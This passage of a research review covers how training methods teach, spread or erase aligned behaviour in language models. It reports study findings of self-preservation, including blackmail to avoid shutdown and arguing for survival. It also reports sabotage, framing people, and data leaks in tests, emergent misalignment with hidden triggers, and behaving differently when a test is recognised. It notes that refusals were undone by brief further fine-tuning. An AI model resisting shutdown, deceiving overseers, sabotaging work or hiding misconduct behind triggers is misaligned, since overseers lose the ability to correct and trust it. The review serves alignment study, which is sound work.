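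De la Fuente and Conmy also tried a richer trait, concern for animals. GPT-4.1 answered 500 everyday questions involving animals, then rewrote its answers to make the concern more explicit. A control version kept the recommendations but gave practical reasons for them. For example, both versions recommend taking a harmless spider outside, the first because spiders may have experiences that matter and the control because it avoids a mess. Models trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts. This is less surprising than the boxing result, because the judge scored expressed concern, which the control answers had left out.

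Training on answers that include reasons can strengthen bad traits too. In 36 test conversations about shutdown or replacement, models trained on answers with explicit first-person reasons to keep running argued hardest for their own survival.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic found the same problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, whereas the test gives the model tools and a goal of its own. They think that in such unfamiliar settings the model falls back on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining, including from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

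Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on situations built to resemble the test. Claude generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to use it. Despite the similarity to the test, this training only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, the scorer used in its RLHF, worked even worse.

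Next, the researchers changed how the assistant declined. They sampled answers from Claude with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. The new answers explained the ethics of the situation more fully. In one, the assistant notes that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to challenge the unfair criterion through proper channels. An answer written without the instructions also rejects sabotage, but mostly discusses the assistant's goals and the rival system's faults.

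In the last dataset, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice, with no temptations for the assistant itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests faster approval and separate limits for actions that are easy to reverse.

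The table shows the average rate of misconduct across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining them with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
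| Advising users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset matched one 28 times its size and also gave the best overall result on a broader, automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Underspecification may explain these results. Ten thousand refusals in similar stories fit the rule "behave well in general", but they also fit "decline when the emails contain a secret". Advice to a grid engineer doesn't fit the second rule, because it involves no such secret and no action for the assistant to decline. The advice and the test mainly share the considerations that bear on the decision.

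Results from production models are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the imitation tests and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those tests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude drafts a user's question, improves it, answers it under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, and then rewrites the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping the final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, almost as high as with no training, while skipping the improvement of the questions raised it to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

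### Stories, tools and later reinforcement learning

If the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, changing what it learned should help even without examples of the right behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on generated stories about AI systems that act in line with the constitution, then on a general set of conversations. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests, but training on 14 million tokens of them reduced misconduct significantly. In later experiments with a different starting model, training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, mostly about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A mix that emphasised stories cut it from 65% to 19%.

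Many of the later stories described a character's inner deliberation and showed the character setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological themes matter, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would be enough.

The training also left a gap between the beliefs the model attributes to Claude and those it reports as its own, even in Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

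Variety in the training situations also helped. Anthropic's reinforcement-learning exercises for harmlessness mostly consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt. The researchers left the requests unchanged but added longer system prompts and descriptions of tools, none of which were useful. With these additions, misconduct in the three tests fell faster during training. The effect was small but significant, and it suggests that what the model learned from the original exercises was partly tied to plain conversation.

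To test whether these gains would last, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary SFT, and the other three had trained on constitution documents before different kinds of SFT. All four kept improving, and the versions that started out better stayed ahead. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it was a weaker test of persistence than training on unrelated tasks would be.

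Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their tests cover a few scenarios, most experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other developers may get different results. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement-learning tasks reward cheating.

### Identical demonstrations, different values

Kutasov and colleagues changed the documents and measured conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether documents can determine which rule a model learns from its demonstrations. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model spec is a document describing how a model should behave.

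Researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified them by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, and then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

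In terms of the formula above, the demonstrations fitted both values equally well, and the documents set the starting odds. The evidence is unusually clean because the fine-tuning data were identical, but it covers only two simple values and one small model.

Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The tests put the model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it may be replaced, and give it a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations with a single question and answer. These are the average rates of misconduct:

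| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone, or using SFT alone, was far less effective than combining them. In the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that these tests used models already trained to follow instructions, whereas training on the documents normally comes first. The method therefore worked even on models that already had some character of their own.

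The advantage of adding the documents also depended on the amount of data. With them, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many demonstrations with reasoning to reach the same rate of misconduct. But at the largest scale tested, up to 80,000 demonstrations, SFT with reasoning alone did almost as well, and misconduct approached zero with both methods. Either the documents mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, or the test had become too easy to reveal a remaining difference.

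A further experiment compared three specs that contained the same five rules. One also explained the values behind the rules, another added many subrules to reach the same length, and the third added nothing. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with the explanations and to 12% with the subrules.

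### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote documents describing a Gemini with the desired traits, and conversations in which an assistant showed them. The conversations were mostly advice on difficult questions, each with a single reply. The four tests were deliberately different:

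- a role-played client pressed the model, acting as a therapist, to endorse delusions;
- an agent could reach its target only by breaking a constraint;
- an agent faced a threat to its goals or its autonomy;
- another model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate a trait.

SFT on the conversations improved results on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly. Midtraining on the documents improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of SFT. The documents were much better than the conversations at teaching the model to state the traits, but early versions of the model could list the traits without reliably acting on them. Getting midtraining to work took weeks, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities.

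The researchers also tried preference pairs in which the rejected answers were written without the trait. Ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the good ones more likely. Razin and colleagues and Ren and Sutherland had studied this failure. A bounded form of DPO sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable, and the team concluded that it wasn't worth using. For these traits, well-made demonstrations were enough to produce conduct that carried over to unfamiliar situations.

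They also produced the opposite failure to the one in the boxing experiment, a rule that was too broad. To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was sensible, but the model began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". With too few examples of clear requests, the data fitted "always ask" just as well as "ask when the request is unclear". Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped with such failures.

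### When documents did not help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. It builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, while documents about aligned AI looked like a promising remedy. OpenAI trained one model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses well, and a second on the same number in which an AI chooses badly. A third model received neither set of documents. OpenAI then trained all three in reasoning, without any safety training.

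On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third model. On agent tasks, the models' average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misconduct more prominent to the model, so it learns good behaviour faster in later training.

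This result conflicts less with Li and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because OpenAI left out demonstrations of good conduct, and Li and colleagues found that documents had little effect without them. OpenAI's documents also described particular choices, whereas the spec documents set out general principles. But the result weakens the idea that stories about good AI are enough to make a model good.

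### When bad examples spread

Bad conduct can also carry over to unfamiliar situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, though it had given none before fine-tuning. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. After the same fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

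Other researchers produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports instead of insecure code. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier training as an assistant. Stopping training early is not a simple remedy, because the model's broader misconduct kept growing along with its skill at the narrow task.

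The most informative control kept the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Models trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned on the original tests. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, as well as their content.

The formula for competing rules shows how this could work. Suppose a malicious assistant would slip a flaw into ordinary code 80% of the time and a well-meaning one 1% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 80. If the user has asked for a flaw, both assistants would write one, so the odds hardly change. A third rule, "write insecure code but otherwise behave well", also fits the data perfectly, which may be why most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless.

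Misconduct learned from narrow training also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some test questions brought out much more misconduct than others. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's internal activations on each question before the narrow training, which suggests that the starting model influences where misconduct appears.

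### Changing what the bad examples mean

Deleting examples of bad behaviour from a dataset often works poorly, as Google DeepMind's filtering experiments showed. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the examples, trains the model with an added instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, and then uses the model without that instruction. The developer wants the model to learn the narrow rule "behave badly when told to", whereas in the boxing experiment the model learned a narrow rule when the researchers wanted a broad one.

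The SFT gradient suggests a second reason this could work, since it is smaller for tokens that already have a high probability. If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the size of the gradient on that token's logit falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training changes the model less.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. But the method may only make misalignment harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues retested models with questions that resembled the training data. GPT-4.1 models trained on the code for teaching purposes had appeared aligned on the usual tests, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing class materials.

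Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the remark was about a fishing trip. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 25% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them as code.

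Inoculation can even create a trigger that produces the unwanted behavior more often than the original trigger did. One dataset contained innocuous personal facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and models trained on it said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the dataset's special format. The researchers retrained the model ten times with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When questioned without the instruction, seven of the ten models gave the name at most 1% of the time, but when the instruction was included, the nine models where inoculation had worked gave it close to 100% of the time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the name back in many cases. The wording of the inoculation prompt matters a great deal, since a different prompt left a much narrower trigger.

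*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revived the suppressed behaviour produced internal activations close to those under the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted how strongly a prompt revived the behaviour better than similarity in text did.

Training on the model's own answers reduces the problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. With the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers. This fits the gradient argument, since a model's own answers are already probable under the prompt. But this didn't help Qwen3-32B.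 Including written-out reasoning in the training data also reduced the hidden misconduct without eliminating it.

### Are the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrations alone. Their data support this, but most of their comparisons changed other things as well as the reasons given for good conduct.

The most serious rival explanation is the quality of the answers. The advice dataset barely worked without the final rewrite, even though Claude had written the original answers under instructions to follow the constitution. Those answers presumably gave reasons too, but weaker ones. Google DeepMind also came to see critique and rewriting as the stage most worth spending resources on. Better answers may give better reasons, but they may also recommend better actions, and the rewrite changed both at once.

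Style is a weaker alternative explanation for the improvement. DeepMind found that its training conversations often opened by validating the user's feelings or by agreeing or disagreeing outright, and that the model picked up both habits. Removing the examples with either kind of opening made that habit less common, but the model resisted delusions about as well as before, so those two habits don't explain the improvement. Less obvious features of a text can still matter, as the irrelevant sentences in the boxing experiment showed.

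Models can also carry good conduct over to unfamiliar situations without explanations to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. It improved significantly on 7 of 10 tests of alignment, including in areas outside its training. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations didn't have this effect, so the gains came from the reward rather than the subject matter. The model also refused more often, but not by enough to explain the gains. A suitable reward can evidently achieve some of what Kutasov and colleagues achieved with reasons, although a model may develop its own reasons during this training.

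The remaining possibility is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Training on imitation tests seems especially likely to teach this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports Anthropic's findings that the features that grew in Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training included some for fake or suspicious content, and that suppressing such features changed the model's behaviour. Yet imitation tests can't be the only source. According to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, although it hadn't trained on imitation tests and Anthropic had removed some training that encouraged such remarks.

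This objection applies less to the advice dataset because it doesn't resemble the tests, but its success was still measured on tests. Some of the improvements that Jagadeesh and colleagues found were in conversations from real use, which look less artificial. In the Claude experiments, researchers could check for test awareness directly by suppressing the features for suspicious content in two models, one trained on advice and the other on imitation tests. If misconduct returned only in the second, test awareness would explain why training on imitation tests worked, but not why training on advice did.

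## What a taught behaviour costs, and whether it lasts

Teaching a model better behaviour or a new skill also changes weights that its other abilities depend on. Those abilities can get worse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and the next round of training can erase the new behaviour or skill in the same way. Mixing in examples of what the model should keep helps with both problems, but the timing matters a great deal.

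### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning used an automatic check of the answer and no KL penalty. Because results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best combinations of new-task and benchmark scores that each method could reach. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. SFT also improved performance on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores substantially, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a large drop.

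The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the model before and after training. A developer can calculate this quantity without any data from the old tasks. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier that learned to sort digits into odd and even after learning to recognise digits and clothing. In the classifier, the size of the change in the weights explained only 34–58%.

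The researchers also used the classifier for a test that would be impractical in a language model. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many sets of labels gave perfect accuracy, and the researchers could work out which set would change the model's behaviour least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The SFT loss therefore doesn't cause forgetting by itself, and much depends on how far the demonstrations are from what the model already does.

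A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly by method A with probability 0.6, correctly by method B with probability 0.2, and wrongly the rest of the time. Rewarding every correct answer equally moves the model towards 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which keeps their original ratio. The KL divergence of this result from the starting model is $\log(1/0.8)$, about 0.22. Demonstrations that always use B lead to an equally accurate model, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.2)$, about 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning finds the closest always-correct policy under simplifying assumptions, which large networks may not meet. They also measure divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above in their proof, although both directions predicted forgetting well in the classifier.

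In one comparison, on the science questions, they used SimPO, a preference method, with correct answers from the SFT data and wrong ones from another model. It caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning. Learning from wrong answers evidently wasn't what protected the old abilities. This comparison covers only one task and one preference method, and it doesn't show how much forgetting DPO on the model's own answers would cause.

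*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss of reward on an earlier task is limited by how much the model changes on that task's own prefixes. The usual KL penalty restricts change only on the current task's prompts, so it prevents forgetting only if the two tasks are similar enough.

### Fresh answers and smaller steps

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tried to isolate what protects a model during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured the average change on others, including safety tests. SFT used correct answers from a larger Llama model. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement-learning method that lacks GRPO's comparison of each answer with its group. The table gives changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on the trained task and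 then on the others:

| Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. That left on-policy data as the most likely explanation, and the researchers tested it with SFT. The model still forgot a lot when it trained on its own correct answers, all sampled before training began. When it instead sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

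The failure of the fixed answers is hard to reconcile with the account in *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the starting model come from the distribution that its proof identifies as closest to that model, so SFT on them should cause little forgetting. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. A possible explanation is that repeated training on a limited set of answers pushes the model past the distribution they came from, and fresh samples correct this.

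The learning rate also accounts for some of the damage. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT but also limited the gain on the new task. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports much less general damage for a comparable gain, though none of the remedies it tested removed the damage entirely. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT looks worse than it should when researchers use a fixed recipe or choose the learning rate by new-task performance alone. This objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings, than to studies that used a single recipe.

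Certain tokens may cause most of the forgetting in SFT. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies tokens in the training data that contradict a confident prediction by the model. These tokens produce some of the largest updates, and leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. But the model may need to learn from some of them. Reward-rectified SFT carries the same risk because it also weakens training on improbable tokens.

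### Reasoning written by another model

Developers often want a demonstrator whose answers differ from the model's own. De la Fuente and Conmy measured how this affects a model's abilities when they trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals or for its own survival. Their main test of ability was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions unrelated to either trait. The original model scored about 73–74%. It scored 67–69% after training on reasoning it had rewritten itself, and 57–60% after training on reasoning rewritten by GPT-4.1 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

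GPT-4.1's rewrites did more damage than the student's own, but they also taught both traits more strongly. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved GPQA scores about as well as the student's did. The damage was greater when the student assigned the text a lower probability, which suggests that similarity to the student matters more than the teacher's ability. But the teachers also differed in other ways, and two other tests, of general knowledge and mathematics, showed no clear extra damage from training on another model's writing.

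De la Fuente and Conmy then looked for a way to keep both the trait and the ability. They used Li and colleagues' training against self-preservation, in which Qwen3-32B learns from about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus. To these they added 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary, unrelated requests, a technique called replay. Misconduct in the table is the average rate in the same study's tests:

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Misconduct |
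|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48.0% | about 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers written to the same spec | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude's answers, without loss on the 5% most surprising tokens | 63.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's ordinary answers | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's ordinary answers later | 71.2% | 41.0% |

Mixing in the ordinary answers from the start kept nearly all the ability and most of the improvement in conduct. Adding them afterwards restored the ability but erased the improvement. The last row comes from a separate earlier run, so the exact differences between it and the other rows are uncertain, but the difference in misconduct is too large to dismiss.

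The source of the ordinary answers mattered too. In the same check, the GPQA score after training on the mixture was 71.7% with Qwen's answers but 38.9% with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests, so general variety in the data can't explain the benefit. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also protects earlier tasks by replaying the model's own answers, but keeps only those that score well. Replaying low-scoring answers didn't bring the same gains.

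A toy model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why even a small amount of replay can matter. Suppose a model produces old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour otherwise, and the two never overlap. If a share $\lambda$ of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, the part of the loss that depends on $\beta$ is

$$-\lambda\log\beta-(1-\lambda)\log(1-\beta)$$

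This is smallest at $\beta=\lambda$. With no replay, the best value is zero, so SFT removes the old behaviour even if nothing was wrong with it. A real model can use the prompt to tell which behaviour fits, so a 5% share of replay doesn't limit it to using an old skill 5% of the time.

Much of the lost ability seems to be suppressed rather than destroyed. In one version of the experiment that trained all the weights, Qwen gave a readable final answer to only about 71% of the GPQA questions, down from 98%. Letting it write longer responses didn't help, and it was less accurate than before on the questions it did answer. De la Fuente and Conmy cite the explanation that training on another model's reasoning pushes a student into an unfamiliar style in which it reasons poorly. That would explain why Qwen recovered quickly when trained on its own answers to unrelated requests. *How to reduce capability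 degradation from off-model SFT* (2026) found that training on about 320 of a model's own earlier answers was often enough to restore lost ability.

### When later training erases the lesson

If training on a few ordinary answers can restore a model's old way of reasoning, it may restore the old behaviour too. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on two finished versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released. Both had been trained on Claude's demonstrations, one of them after training on documents about the spec. De la Fuente and Conmy then used SFT to train both further on harmless, generic requests with answers in the student's own words.

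GPQA scores recovered in both models while misconduct rose. At its worst point, the version trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, and the version trained on documents first had lost 39%. Mixing the model's own ordinary answers into the original training also made the improvement last longer than training on demonstrations alone did. The comparison between the two released models rests on a single run, so its direction is more reliable than the exact figures.

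Later training erased more of the taught behaviour when it updated the same LoRA adapter than when it updated a new adapter or all the weights. Behaviour first taught through an adapter survived about as well as behaviour taught by changing all the weights.

Training for longer may not make a taught behaviour last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) described a rebound, in which a fine-tuned model quickly returns towards its pretrained behaviour when it is later trained in the opposite direction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave base models different amounts of SFT in one direction, then trained them on reversed or unrelated data. The models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the original training had lasted.

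Teaching a behaviour earlier doesn't make it permanent either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) built the desired character into a model from the beginning of pretraining, but continued training still weakened it. Replaying 5% safety data during the later training recovered most of the loss. A developer may therefore need to replay ordinary answers while teaching the behaviour, and examples of the behaviour while teaching anything else.

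Most of these tests use SFT as the later training. Kutasov and colleagues' better-trained models did keep their advantages through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness. De la Fuente and Conmy leave open whether taught behaviour would survive reinforcement learning aimed only at improving ability, which is closer to what developers do to a model after SFT.

### Few tests of lessons taught by preferences

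Few comparable tests exist for behaviour taught by preferences. In one, from the DeLoop experiments on agents, further SFT undid part of what DPO had taught. Preference training therefore does not guarantee that a behaviour will last, even when the later demonstrations come from the same kind of task.

Most of the other evidence concerns refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied models that had learned to refuse harmful requests through SFT and DPO. After further SFT on only 100 harmless examples, the models answered more than half of the harmful requests in a standard test. Their scores on general tests fell much less. The main comparisons used finished chat models and copies with extra SFT on refusals, so they can't show whether refusals taught by SFT last better or worse than those taught by DPO. The study didn't include RLHF with PPO.

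Like the lost GPQA scores, the refusals were mostly suppressed rather than erased, and ten safety examples were enough to restore them after this small amount of training. Guo and colleagues found that the models' internal activations still carried a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it near the output. When they copied the original model's final-layer activations into the altered model at the start of its reply, 97% of the lost preference for refusing came back.

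More preference data may make a taught behaviour last longer. *LoX* (2025) used DPO with different amounts of data to teach safety to LLaMA-2-7B, then fine-tuned the resulting models on school mathematics. Models trained on more preference data kept more of their safety. This differs from the rapid rebound after SFT of any length, possibly because *LoX* added new examples rather than more steps on the same examples, and because mathematics doesn't directly oppose the safety training.

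Training in stages can also weaken what a model learned earlier. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) examines DPO followed by SFT and finds that each stage optimises the model only for its own objective. In its example, some weights serve both objectives well, but training in sequence doesn't reach them. Later rounds of DPO can disrupt preferences learned in earlier ones. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) checks every objective after each round, both on average and pair by pair, because a steady average can hide large changes in which preferences a model keeps.

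A fair comparison of how well behaviours taught by each method last would teach the same behaviour to two copies of a model, one with demonstrations and one with preferences, until both showed it equally often, then give both the same later training. It would also need to test behaviours besides refusal, which Guo and colleagues' results suggest is unusually fragile.
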